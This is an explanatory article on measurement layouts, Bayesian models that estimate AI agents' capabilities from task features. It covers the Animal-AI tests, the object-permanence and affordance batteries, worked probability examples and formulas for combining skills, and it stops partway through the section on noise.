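# Measurement layouts for inferring AI capabilities from task features

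## Why a test score does not reveal a capability

A measurement layout is a statistical model that estimates what an AI agent can do from the individual test items it passes and fails. The model combines these results with a description of each item, such as how far away a reward was, how small it was and whether a wall hid it. From these it estimates capabilities that nobody can observe directly, like how far the agent can navigate or how small an object it can see. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for agents that move about a simulated arena. Researchers have since applied it to contests between groups of agents and to language models.

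Measurement layouts address the problem that an agent can fail the same test for different reasons. For example, an agent is in an arena with ramps and three walls. A reward goes out of sight behind one of the walls, and the agent does not fetch it. To succeed, it had to know that the reward still existed (psychologists call this object permanence), remember which wall hid it, and find a way there over the ramps. An agent that lacks any one of these abilities gets the same score, but which ability it lacks affects how it will do on other tests. An agent that cannot climb ramps may do well with hidden rewards on flat ground, but an agent without object permanence will still fail there.

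Successes are ambiguous too. In a blog post for the Cambridge group behind the method, Voudouris retells a story that the naturalist George Romanes published in 1892 about a cat that opened a latched door. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people she had watched, or found the movement by trial and error. She could probably open a slightly different door if she understood the latch, but probably not if she had only learned a sequence of movements.

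### Averages and category scores

A test score is usually the share of items passed, which depends on the items as much as on the agent. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If 1,000 trials were added with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passed them all, its success rate would rise to about 95 per cent, though it would navigate no better than before. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent that scores 80 per cent is probably better than one that scores 50 per cent on the same test, but that both may be poor if the items were trivial. Two agents that score 99 per cent may also differ in ways that the test was too easy to reveal.

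Agents with the same average score can behave very differently. Burnell and colleagues describe two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An operator could keep the first car off winding roads in heavy fog, but no comparable rule would make the second car safe.

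Reporting a separate score for each category of item, such as memory, navigation or object permanence, helps only somewhat, because a category score is still an average and still rises when someone adds easy items to the category. A worse problem is that an item seldom requires only the skill its category is named after. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition for agents in a simulated arena, had a category for support and gravity. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports that the stronger entrants passed 30.6 per cent of its items on average, while a hand-written program that steers towards food-coloured pixels passed 40.7 per cent. Neither figure is a good measure of how well an agent understands gravity. The program contains no physics. The organisers looked at the entrants' behaviour and found that many failed to recognise food in the upper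 half of their field of view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. This perceptual weakness accounts for part of the entrants' poor performance in the category.

### Working back from results to causes

Comparing items that differ in their demands can separate the causes. A demand is a feature that makes an item harder by requiring more of some capability. For example, a greater distance to the reward requires more navigation. Suppose the agent that missed the hidden reward does well on other items with complicated routes and on items that tax memory. Poor navigation and poor memory then become unlikely explanations, and a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely one. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. It also supports a prediction that the agent will probably fail a new item with a high demand for object permanence.

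Bayesian inference expresses "unlikely" and "most likely" as probabilities. The *prior* is the probability of each possible description of the agent before any results come in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed result if a given description were true. Multiplying the two for every description and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, which is the probability of each description given the result. The posterior after one item becomes the prior for the next.

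Suppose an agent's navigation and vision are each either strong or weak, and the four combinations are equally likely, with a starting probability of 0.25 each. A strong skill succeeds with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. The agent first fails an item that needs both skills. Neither skill can make up for the other on this item, so the chance of passing is the product of the two probabilities: 0.81 for an agent strong in both, 0.09 for an agent strong in one, and 0.01 for an agent weak in both. The chances of failing are therefore 0.19, 0.91 and 0.99. The agent then passes an item that needs only navigation.

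| Navigation | Vision | Prior | Chance of failing the first item | Posterior after the failure | Chance of passing the second item | Posterior after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 0.250 | 0.19 | 0.063 | 0.9 | 0.145 |
| strong | weak | 0.250 | 0.91 | 0.303 | 0.9 | 0.694 |
| weak | strong | 0.250 | 0.91 | 0.303 | 0.1 | 0.077 |
| weak | weak | 0.250 | 0.99 | 0.330 | 0.1 | 0.084 |

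The probability that vision is weak is the sum of the second and fourth rows. It starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.63 after the failure. The probability that navigation is weak is then also 0.63, because the failure counts equally against both skills. After the pass, the probability of weak vision rises again, to 0.78, and that of weak navigation drops to 0.16. The second item did not involve vision, but passing it makes weak navigation a less likely explanation for the earlier failure, and so makes weak vision more likely.

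The result of this calculation depends heavily on the choice of items. If the agent had failed the navigation item, the probability of weak vision would have fallen back to 0.54, because poor navigation would explain most of the evidence. If it had instead failed a second item that needs both skills, the probability of each weakness would be 0.68, and no number of further items of that kind could separate the two. A long run of passes on navigation items would raise the probability of weak vision only to about 0.83, because an agent strong in both skills still fails the first item 19% of the time. Raising it further requires an item that depends on vision and involves either no navigation or only easy navigation.

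Strong and weak are crude labels, and a measurement layout replaces them with degrees. It expresses a capability on the same scale as the demand that it meets, and most of its formulas begin with the *margin*, capability minus demand. The *logistic function* turns a margin m into a probability:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of zero gives a success probability of 0.5. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising from near 0 for large negative margins to near 1 for large positive ones. So an agent with capability 5 passes an item of demand 3 with probability 0.88 and an item of demand 7 with probability 0.12. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the worked example correspond to margins of roughly 2.2 and −2.2.

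Burnell and colleagues plot an agent's success against item difficulty and locate its capability at the point where the curve drops. This also keeps the thousand easy trials from inflating the capability estimate. When the reward is straight ahead, the demand is tiny, and the model already predicts that even a mediocre navigator will pass nearly every time. Passes at that rate are no evidence of greater capability, however many there are. This holds only if the difficulty scale is right and the curve describes the agent reasonably well, which is an assumption about the agent and needs checking.

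Prediction offers a way to check it. Burden argues that prediction is the purpose of evaluation anyway, because anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is forecasting how it will perform on new instances. The usual measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), averaged over many items. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

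In the worked example, the agent's chance of passing a third item that needs only vision is 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 0.9, or about 0.28. A forecast based on its average so far, one pass in two, would be 0.50. If the agent fails, the squared error is 0.08 for the first forecast and 0.25 for the second. If it passes, the errors are 0.52 and 0.25. One item is therefore very weak evidence about which forecast is better. Over many items like this one, the errors would average about 0.20 and 0.25, provided the 0.28 is correct.

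### Many test-takers or one

Nearly all the methods psychologists use to separate abilities require data from many test-takers. Factor analysis uses a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. If people who do well on one test of mental rotation also tend to do well on another, while their vocabulary scores vary separately, the analysis attributes the pattern to a factor that the two rotation tests share. Structural equation modelling, which developed from factor analysis, lets researchers propose a structure of abilities and test it against the data. It generally assumes linear relations between the variables and requires a large sample. A single agent supplies only one row, which is not enough to calculate correlations across test-takers.

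Item response theory models performance at the level of individual items. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is the logistic function of the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. This is the same curve as above, but item response theory estimates the difficulty from how a population of test-takers did on the item. With only one test-taker, each item has only one result, and a failure can always mean either a harder item or a less able agent. A measurement layout avoids this ambiguity by taking the demand from the item itself, such as the reward's distance of 30 units, which is the same for every agent.

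Burden and colleagues gave a further reason in 2023 for wanting estimates for a single agent. They argued that ability and difficulty in item response theory are relative to the population, so an agent's ability can change when other systems join the pool, and the pool of AI systems changes all the time. This objection is a little too strong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists "specific objectivity" and "test-free measurement" among the properties that give the Rasch model its special standing. Where the data fit that model, the difference in ability between two test-takers does not depend on which items they took. But the zero point of the scale is still a convention, often the average of the group. An ability of 0.8 above the average of last year's models is therefore hard to interpret next year, or for someone who has one agent and one job for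 it. A navigation capability in units of distance can be interpreted without reference to a group.

Population methods remain very useful where a population exists. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites work from 2025 in which Kipnis and colleagues fitted such models to six language-model benchmarks and reduced 28,632 items to less than 3 per cent of that number, without having to specify in advance what made any item hard. A measurement layout can estimate the capabilities of a single agent, but its builder must specify what makes items hard. This requires someone who knows the domain to decide which features matter and how they combine. The battery, meaning the set of items that measures the agent, must also be large and varied enough to make up for the missing test-takers. Researchers in animal cognition and child development have worked in a similar way for decades. They have few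 subjects and their experiments are laborious, so they put their effort into items that control for one explanation at a time.

### Animal-AI and the origin of the method

Animal-AI applies that style of experiment to software agents. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a virtual laboratory. The agent, about one unit wide, moves in a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units among walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. It gains reward from food-like objects and loses reward over time and when it touches harmful objects. It passes an item if its total reward reaches a threshold the experimenter chose. In one test of object permanence, the agent is frozen while a green sphere drops behind a blue wall, and must then find the sphere. Crosby and colleagues ran the first Animal-AI competition in 2019 with 60 teams, which had four months to train their agents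 in any arenas they liked. The agents received the view of the arena as pixels and could only move forwards or backwards and turn. The test had 300 tasks with three variants each, making 900 items in 12 categories. It stayed hidden, and a team that submitted an agent learned only how many items the agent had passed. A configuration file fixes the size and position of every object, so anyone who has the file can work out afterwards how large each reward was and how far away it was.

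The idea of measuring abilities instead of task scores is older than the competition. José Hernández-Orallo's preprint *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguished between evaluating systems for what they do and evaluating them for what they are able to do or to learn. The resulting journal article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), contrasted "task-oriented" with "ability-oriented" measurement. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, concludes from this distinction that task scores suit specialised systems, while general systems call for measures of ability. At a June 2021 workshop of the US standards agency NIST, Hernández-Orallo presented slides outlining a procedure for inferring a system's capability profile, drawing up a matching profile for the problem, and estimating performance from the two together.

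Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, then reanalysed the Animal-AI results. They plotted the success of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest items against features of each item, such as the distance and size of the reward. Agents with the same average score had quite different patterns of failure. The plots showed the agents' limits, and a decision tree could predict results from the features, but no model yet inferred several capabilities together and attached an uncertainty to each. Burden and colleagues introduced such a model in 2023 and tried it on the 68 competition agents and on 30 simulated agents that took a battery of object-permanence tests. They published a rewritten version of the paper in October 2025.

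## Choosing the task features and building the test battery

A measurement layout can attribute results only to recorded properties of the test items, so building one starts with a list of these properties, called *task features*. Examples include the reward's distance and the colour of a wall. Some features are demands. Others may reveal a *bias*, which is a tendency of the agent, such as turning right, that affects its success even though the task does not require it. The rest should make no difference to any agent, but the builder needs to check this.

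### Sorting features by theory and by results

Burnell and colleagues first sorted the features of their 99 Animal-AI items by theory. They classed a feature as relevant if it should make the task harder, as fog does for a self-driving car, and as irrelevant if it should not, like the colour of an obstacle. The classification depends on the task, since the colour of a traffic light is relevant to driving. They expected the reward's size, its distance and whether it lay in front of or behind the agent to be relevant. They expected its colour (green or yellow) and its side (left or right) to be irrelevant. They coded each item by hand from the competition's records, and reversed the size scale so that a higher number meant a smaller, harder reward. A demand has to be scaled this way, so that success should fall or stay level as the demand rises.

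Burnell and colleagues then correlated each feature with success across all 68 agents. The correlations were −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for a reward behind the agent, −0.13 for a small reward, −0.08 for colour and 0.02 for side. All of these are weak, and those for colour and size are close, so the correlations alone would not have shown clearly which features matter. The team kept features with low correlations if theory gave a reason for them to matter. That seems sensible with 99 items, because however many agents are tested, the apparent effect of a feature still depends on how those items happen to combine size, colour and the other features.

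Correlations across many agents can also hide the biases of individual agents, because agents that favour the left and agents that favour the right cancel each other out. One agent, Sparklemotion, did much better with rewards on one side, although side made almost no difference on average across agents. Burden and colleagues left colour out of their 2023 model of the competition agents. They treated the reward's distance, its size and whether it was behind the agent as demands, and used its side to estimate each agent's left-right bias.

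Burnell and colleagues drew an *agent characteristic grid* for each agent. Each axis is a task feature, and each cell shows how many items have that combination of values and, by its colour, how often the agent passed them. An agent called Juohmaru succeeded when rewards were large and close but failed as they became smaller and more distant. Sparklemotion had a similar success rate, but its passes and failures were scattered over the grid. Averaging the cells instead of the items gives a score that does not rise when someone adds easy items to a well-filled cell. In this dataset the score correlated at 0.96 with the plain success rate, so it changed the ranking of the agents very little. The two would differ more on a test with a different mix of items.

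A grid can reveal patterns before anyone writes a model, but it shows only two features. If rain matters only when there is also fog and heavy traffic, grids of feature pairs may not show it. To use more features at once, Burnell and colleagues trained a decision tree, a predictor that splits items by one feature after another. Given the agent's identity and the three relevant features, it mispredicted 20.6 per cent of the results they had set aside. Adding colour and side reduced the error rate only to 19.7 per cent, which suggests that the three features held most of the predictive information in the five.

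Predicting from each agent's average gave an error rate of 33.6 per cent. This comparison probably overstates the tree's advantage, because the baseline appears to have guessed passes and failures at random in proportion to the agent's average. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, which avoids this problem, fell from 0.176 for the averages to 0.154 for the tree with three features, a smaller but still useful improvement.

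### A battery for object permanence

Burnell and colleagues had to work with items that other people had designed for a competition, but researchers who design their own items can choose the features in advance. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) introduced such a battery, O-PIAAGETS, in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. It has more than 13,000 items that require object permanence and over 250,000 simpler ones. For their 2023 study, Burden and colleagues took three types of task from it, all adapted from experiments on animals.

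The cup task comes from a primate test in which an experimenter hides food under one of three cups. In the Animal-AI version, the agent watches a reward drop behind one of three barriers and must climb a ramp to reach it. It cannot go back once it has taken a ramp, so it gets only one choice. In the grid task, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and the agent must drop into the right one. The chick task follows an experiment on newly hatched chicks. A reward rolls away from the agent, then the lights go out for several time steps while the reward veers to one side and ends up behind a wall. When the lights come back on, the agent must work out where the reward is from the fact that only one side has anywhere to hide it.

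Each task also has control items that look much the same but do not require object permanence. The cup controls have transparent walls or none, the holes in the grid controls are too shallow to hide the reward, and the reward stays in view in the chick controls. A further 521 basic items test whether the agent can approach a reward, go round obstacles, use ramps and avoid lava, which ends the attempt. Researchers cannot assume that a program will seek the reward and know how to get to it, as they usually can with a chick or an ape seeking food.

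| Task type | Items that require object permanence | Items that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 359 | 239 |
| Grid | 191 | 239 |
| Chick | 36 | 1,195 |
| Basic | 0 | 521 |

The 2023 version of the paper reports 2,188 unique items, but these counts add up to 2,780. Some items may appear under more than one type, though the paper does not explain the difference. The paper lists the following features.

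| Feature | Range | Role in the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the reward | 0 to 56 | demand on navigation |
| Size of the reward | 0.5 to 4 | demand on vision (smaller is harder) |
| Time the reward spends out of sight | 0 to 4 seconds | demand on memory and object permanence |
| Number of alternative places for the reward | 1 to 11 | demand on object permanence |
| Barrier that hides the reward | absent or present | determines whether the item requires object permanence |
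| Ramp, platform, lava (three features) | absent or present | a separate demand for each |
| Direction of the reward | left, ahead or right | possible bias |
| Transparent walls | absent or present | none |
| Reward visible when the agent chooses | no or yes | none |
| Red, green and blue values of the barrier's colour (three features) | 0 to 255 each | none |

Distance and size were easy to turn into demands because they are already measured in units. Object permanence was harder, since psychologists usually treat it as something a child or animal either has or lacks. Burden and colleagues assumed that a task demands more of it when the reward stays out of sight for longer and could be in more places. This is a plausible hypothesis about the ability, but an agent might cope equally well with two hiding places and eleven.

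### Which controls remove which explanations

Each control is useful because a particular rival explanation for an agent's success or failure predicts a different result on it.

| Rival explanation | Items that test it | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot steer, climb a ramp or avoid lava | basic items and controls with a visible reward | it fails these too |
| It has learned a fixed route, such as forwards and then left | items with the reward in different places | it passes only where the route happens to lead to the reward |
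| It chooses a hiding place at random | cup and grid items | it passes at most 1 in 3 with three cups and 1 in 12 with twelve holes |
| It goes to where it last saw the reward | chick items with a dark period | it goes to the wrong place |
| It goes behind the largest wall | cup items, with walls of equal width, and grid items, with no walls | it does no better than chance |

The last two rows show why the battery combines such different tasks. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that an agent could do well on cup and grid items by returning to where the reward vanished, without understanding that the reward still exists. The dark period prevents this strategy from working. Going behind the largest wall would solve many chick items but would not help with cups or holes.

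Their experiment shows how the controls work. They ran 4,202 O-PIAAGETS items on trained agents and on a hand-written program that approaches any reward it can see, avoids lava and steers round walls. The program has no memory, so it cannot have object permanence. It passed 58 per cent of the grid controls but only 4 per cent of the grid items with a hidden reward. Thirty children aged four to seven played a small subset of the items and passed 71 per cent of the controls and 69 per cent of the hidden-reward items. The program's large drop is what one would expect from an agent that can get around the arena but loses track of hidden rewards.

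On the chick items, however, the same program passed 68 per cent of the controls and 49 per cent of the items that require object permanence. An agent can evidently do quite well on this task by often ending up on the correct side by accident, so the chick items alone would be poor evidence of object permanence.

Controls also help identify uninformative failures. Voudouris and colleagues trained one agent with Dreamer-v3, a learning algorithm that builds an internal model of its environment, on all the basic and control items. The agent later passed none of the cup items with a hidden reward, but it also passed only 1 per cent of the cup controls, so it would probably have failed the hidden versions even if it had object permanence. On the grid task, its score fell from 70 per cent on the controls to 6 per cent on the hidden items. Some of this drop may be due to unfamiliarity rather than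 a lack of object permanence, because the agent had practised on those controls but had never met the hidden versions. Controls that the agent had not trained on would allow a cleaner comparison.

Some comparative psychologists doubt that this process can ever settle the question. *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) makes this argument about claims of causal reasoning in chimpanzees. For any finite set of items, someone can invent another strategy that would pass them all. But a battery can still distinguish between the explanations its builder has thought of, and this is often enough to predict how an agent will behave on similar tasks. The conclusion that an agent "has object permanence" should come with a list of the rival explanations that the items ruled out.

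### Rules for designing the items

The builder should vary the features independently. In the competition items that Burnell and colleagues analysed, distance had a correlation of 0.66 with the reward being behind the agent. When an agent failed to get a distant reward, it therefore often could not see that reward at the start, so the effects of the two demands are hard to separate. Including near rewards behind the agent and distant ones in front of it solves the problem. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, because four yes-or-no features, three directions and four levels each of distance, size, time and number of places already give 12,288 combinations. A program that generates items can instead draw each feature's value independently at random, which keeps the correlations low with far fewer items.

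Some features depend on each other because of how the tasks are built. Cup and grid items always contain ramps, and barrier colour applies only to items with a barrier. The cup items were also the only object permanence items without platforms, so for one simulated agent that could handle only cups, the 2023 model inferred a weakness with platforms. These dependencies are a reason to add items from outside the main tasks, such as ones with platforms and a visible reward.

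A battery also needs items that demand a lot of one capability and very little of the others. Suppose an agent manages a ramp only 5 per cent of the time. On 100 three-cup items that involve a ramp, it would pass about 5 with perfect object permanence and about 2 by guessing, so the results would hardly distinguish the two cases. If it managed ramps 95 per cent of the time, it would pass about 95 and 32 respectively. Burnell and colleagues therefore advise testing simple skills first, then complex ones within the range where the agent is already competent.

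A battery needs items that combine skills as well as items that isolate them. Rutar (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, argues that existing benchmarks can detect isolated skills with objects but cannot detect a failure to integrate them. For example, an agent might remember positions and navigate well but fail whenever a task requires both.

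The levels of each demand should include those at which agents begin to fail. Under the logistic curve, the information that an item provides about a capability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 when capability equals demand and about 0.018 when capability exceeds demand by four units, so one item at the agent's limit provides about as much information as 14 of the easier ones. Nobody knows the limit in advance, so it makes sense to start with widely spaced levels and then add items where the results begin to change. Most rewards in the competition data were 20 to 35 units from the agent, with none at 5 to 10 or 45 to 50. If an agent's limit were 7 units, those items would show only that the limit was below the usual distances.

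Builders should also record features that seem irrelevant. Burden and colleagues recorded the colour of the barriers in O-PIAAGETS but did not use it, and one of their simulated agents failed when barriers were very green. The model's designers knew the battery well and still overlooked some features. Builders can add a recorded feature to a revised model without running the agent again.

The chick items show that a model can misjudge an agent when the battery has too few items of an important kind and no feature to describe them. Only 36 of the 586 items that require object permanence are chick items, compared with 359 cup items. An agent that always goes to where it last saw the reward could pass every cup and grid item, fail every chick item and still score 94 per cent. In the 2023 study, the model wrongly inferred that two simulated agents with this strategy had object permanence. Burden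 and colleagues suggest giving the chick items more weight. That would make the failures count for more, but the model would still have to attribute them to something else, because no recorded feature describes whether the agent last saw the reward at its hiding place. Recording that feature and generating more chick items would be a better remedy. The larger selection in the 2024 study had much the same imbalance, with 126 chick items among the 1,830 that require object permanence.

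### Affordances and the GIBSONA battery

A later battery extends the approach beyond object permanence to affordances, the actions that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent. A gap in a wall, for example, lets an agent through if the agent is narrow enough. Danaja Rutar and colleagues published the battery, GIBSONA (General Interaction Battery: Simple Object Navigation and Affordances), in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2025. Markelius explains in *AI affordance understanding* that the team chose interactive tests because affordances depend on the relation between an agent and its surroundings. The team built the tasks in Animal-AI, trained several reinforcement learning agents there, and generated many variations of the tasks in each part of the battery.

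Affordances complicate the choice of features, because a task's demand may depend on the agent's body as well as the object. A gap two units wide is easy for an agent one unit wide and impossible for an agent three units wide. The gap's width relative to the agent's would therefore be a better feature for the measurement layout than its absolute width, which would work only if every agent were the same width.

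### The cost of features, and an example with text

Burden and colleagues consider the need for detailed domain knowledge and robust batteries the biggest obstacle to building measurement layouts. Much of the labelling in Animal-AI takes little effort because the configuration files already contain most of the values. It takes more effort to decide what could affect success and to design items that separate the possibilities. For existing benchmarks, someone also has to label every item. Burnell and colleagues could do this by hand for 99 items, but they expect larger collections to need automation or crowd-workers.

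Demands can be difficult to quantify in text tasks. Putting a number on "reasoning depth", for example, requires a rule for counting steps. Suppose a question asks for the price of a £50 coat after it is reduced by 20 per cent and then by another £5. Working out the 20 per cent, subtracting it and then subtracting the £5 takes three steps, while multiplying 50 by 0.8 and subtracting 5 takes two.

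One solution is to generate questions whose depth follows from their construction. For example, the agent might read a short text saying that a coin is in a tin, the tin is in a drawer, the drawer is in a desk and the desk is in the study, and then have to name the room the coin is in. The depth is four, because it takes four statements to get from the coin to the room. If the study were the only room mentioned, the agent could answer without following the chain. So each text should contain three chains that end in different rooms, with the sentences in random order. Guessing a room would then succeed one time in three.

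Deeper questions would normally need longer texts, which would make failures of reasoning hard to tell apart from failures of reading. The generator can keep every text at twelve sentences by changing the lengths of the other two chains. A question of depth two would have chains of two, five and five sentences, and a question of depth six would have chains of six, three and three. A second set of 24-sentence texts with the same depths would show the effect of length. Questions of depth one serve as the basic items. An agent that fails them cannot find or use a single stated fact, so its failures on deeper questions are weak evidence about its reasoning.

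The builder should also record whether the agent may write out intermediate steps, because doing so can turn a hard chain into a series of easy look-ups. A depth limit of five on these texts might not hold for the question about the coat, because a step there is a different kind of operation.

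## Writing the model that links capabilities to success

A measurement layout combines a battery with recorded features and a set of formulas that turn an agent's capabilities and an item's features into a probability of success. Burden and colleagues define the layout as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first, and the formula for this dependence is called a *linking function*. The equations and figures below are from the 2023 version of their paper, so anyone who reuses them should compare them with the October 2025 rewrite.

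### What the graph contains

The graph has four kinds of node.

| Node | Known in advance? | Differs between items? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task feature | yes | yes | distance to the reward |
| Profile element | no | no | navigation capability |
| Intermediate performance | no | yes | chance that navigation succeeds on this item |
| Result | observed after the attempt | yes | pass or fail |

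The *profile* consists of the agent's capabilities, its biases and its *noise level*, which is meant to capture variation that the rest of the model doesn't explain. Task features and profile elements have no arrows pointing to them, and the result has no arrows leading away from it. The intermediate performances lie in between and allow an item to depend on several capabilities at once. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which applies the method to populations of agents that act together, calls these intermediate performances partial performance nodes.

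The graph for the Animal-AI Olympics model repeats eight nodes for each of 69 items, but it has only one set of four profile nodes, which connects to every copy. This makes inference possible, because a single navigation value has to account for all 69 results. The model also assumes that the agent's profile stays the same throughout the test. That is reasonable for a trained program that no longer learns, but less so for a child or a system that remembers earlier items.

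Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The Olympics model has an arrow from the left-right bias to navigation but none from the bias to vision. If an agent overlooks objects at the left edge of its view, the model can only represent this as a navigation problem.

### Capabilities in the units of their demands

The margin makes sense only if capability and demand share a unit, so each capability is measured in the same unit as its demand. If the items record distance in metres, navigation capability is also measured in metres. In Burden and colleagues' example, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres does very well when rewards are much nearer than that and fails when they are much farther away.

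At exactly 20 metres the margin is zero, and the logistic formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success. A capability is therefore the demand at which the agent succeeds half the time, provided nothing else limits it. This 50 per cent is unrelated to guessing, which would succeed one time in three with three cups. It is also a lower standard than people usually mean by an ability. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a capability to that of a high jumper who clears any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above it. Under the logistic formula, a two-metre jumper clears a two-metre bar on half the attempts. For 90 per cent success, the demand has to be 2.2 units below the capability, and for 99 per cent it has to be 4.6 units below.

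These distances depend on the unit. Suppose the agent with a capability of 20 metres faces a reward 21 metres away. The margin is −1 and the predicted success is 0.27. If the builder records the same distances in centimetres, the margin is −100 and the prediction is practically zero. In kilometres the margin is −0.001 and the prediction is 0.50. A more general formula avoids this problem by including a slope *a*, where σ stands for the logistic function:

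probability of success = σ(a × (capability − demand))

In item response theory, the slope is called discrimination, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists it with difficulty and guessing as the three parameters an item can have. Burden and colleagues use a slope of 1 in all their printed formulas, so their choice of units determines how sharply the probability of success falls. Their Olympics model records distance on a compressed scale from 0 to 5.3, so the probability falls gradually. Their object permanence model uses distances from 0 to 56, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12 over only four units, so the predicted chance of successful navigation is close to 0 or 1 at most distances.

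Language tasks rarely come with natural units. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on about 19,500 benchmark questions, using demand ratings from 0 to 5 that two language models had assigned on dimensions such as social cognition and episodic memory. They treat each level as e (about 2.7) times as difficult as the one below it and express capabilities on the logarithm of that scale, so a capability of 3 matches a demand of level 3. In the formula, this multiplication only amounts to assuming that every step up the rating scale lowers the margin by the same amount. A question that does not require a capability gets a rating of 0 and drops out of the calculation for that capability.

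Prunty and colleagues also fix the slope at 1, arguing that a single agent's results cannot separate it from the scale of the capabilities and demands. This is too pessimistic for one capability with a well-varied demand. For example, success rates of 0.88 at demand 3 and 0.50 at demand 5 imply both a capability of 5 and a slope of 1. But separate slopes would probably be very hard to estimate for eight dimensions whose demands tend to rise together, so fixing them is a sensible simplification.

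### Combining several skills

When an item requires several capabilities, the builder has to decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Navigation and vision in Animal-AI are non-compensatory, because good navigation doesn't help an agent that cannot see the reward. Burden and colleagues therefore multiply the two success probabilities, which works like a logical "and".

The psychologist Susan Whitely published a closely related item response model in 1980. It multiplies together one logistic term for each component of an item, so a test-taker needs every component to solve the item. Like other item response models, hers estimates difficulty from a population of test-takers.

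Other skills are compensatory. For example, someone with a poor memory for things they have to do later may manage by planning in a structured way. For such cases, the model can average the margins before applying the logistic function. Prunty and colleagues, who give this example, prefer a mean to a sum because questions require different numbers of capabilities. With a sum, eight margins of 0.5 would add up to 4 and give a predicted success of 0.98, while one such margin would give 0.62. The mean gives 0.62 in both cases.

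The *soft minimum* covers the range between the mean and the weakest link. For K required capabilities with margins m₁ to m_K, Prunty and colleagues calculate

pooled margin = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

and then add an intercept, a constant for the agent's overall tendency to succeed, before applying the logistic function. The exponential gives low margins more weight than high ones, and the temperature τ sets how much more. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary mean. As τ grows, the lowest margin dominates.

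Comparing two agents shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an item requires two skills and the intercept is zero. Agent A has margins of 3 and −1, and agent B has margins of 1 and 1.

| Rule | Predicted success of A | Predicted success of B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the margins | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 5 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
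| Lowest margin only | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The mean gives both agents the same prediction. The soft minimum lowers A's prediction because A's skills are uneven, and leaves B's unchanged. At τ = 1 with no intercept, the soft minimum gives exactly the harmonic mean of the separate success probabilities, because 1/σ(m) = 1 + e^(−m). The pooled margin exceeds the lowest margin by at most ln(K)/τ, which is about 0.42 for eight capabilities and τ = 5.

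The product and the lowest margin give almost the same prediction for A but quite different ones for B, because the product treats each skill as a separate chance to fail. With seven skills, all equal to their demands, the product gives 0.5⁷, or less than 1 per cent, while the lowest margin gives 50 per cent. The product suits an agent that has to see the reward, then climb a ramp, then avoid lava, if failures at these steps are roughly independent. If the same lapse tends to spoil several steps at once, the product will predict too many failures.

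With the mean, adding a requirement to an item can raise the predicted success. Suppose an item requires one skill, for which the agent has a margin of −1. The predicted success is 0.27. If the item also requires a second skill that the agent finds easy, with a margin of 3, the prediction rises to 0.73. The soft minimum has the same fault to a lesser degree, giving 0.42 at τ = 1 and 0.30 at τ = 5. A product avoids this fault because adding a requirement can never raise it.

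Prunty and colleagues used the soft minimum and chose τ by testing which values let the model recover the capabilities of simulated agents. The formula should include only the capabilities that the item requires, because even a margin of zero adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum in the soft minimum, whereas it would add nothing to the sum in a mean.

Burden and colleagues mention the generalised mean as another way to move between "and" and "or". It raises the probabilities to a power, averages them and takes the corresponding root. A large negative power approximates the minimum, and a large positive one the maximum. A plain minimum would be simpler, but their fitting software, PyMC, uses the slope of the formulas to search for plausible profiles, so the formulas can't have abrupt switches.

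### Biases, noise and priors

The model adds the effect of a bias to the margin, giving σ(capability − demand + bias effect). In Animal-AI, the bias effect is the agent's left-right bias multiplied by the side of the reward, which is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right. A positive bias raises the margin for rewards on the right and lowers it by the same amount for rewards on the left. The bias has the same unit as the capability, so an agent with a bias of 1 can reach rewards on its right as if they were one unit closer.

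The noise level allows for results that capabilities and biases do not explain. The model mixes its prediction with a constant:

predicted success = (1 − noise level) × performance + noise level × constant

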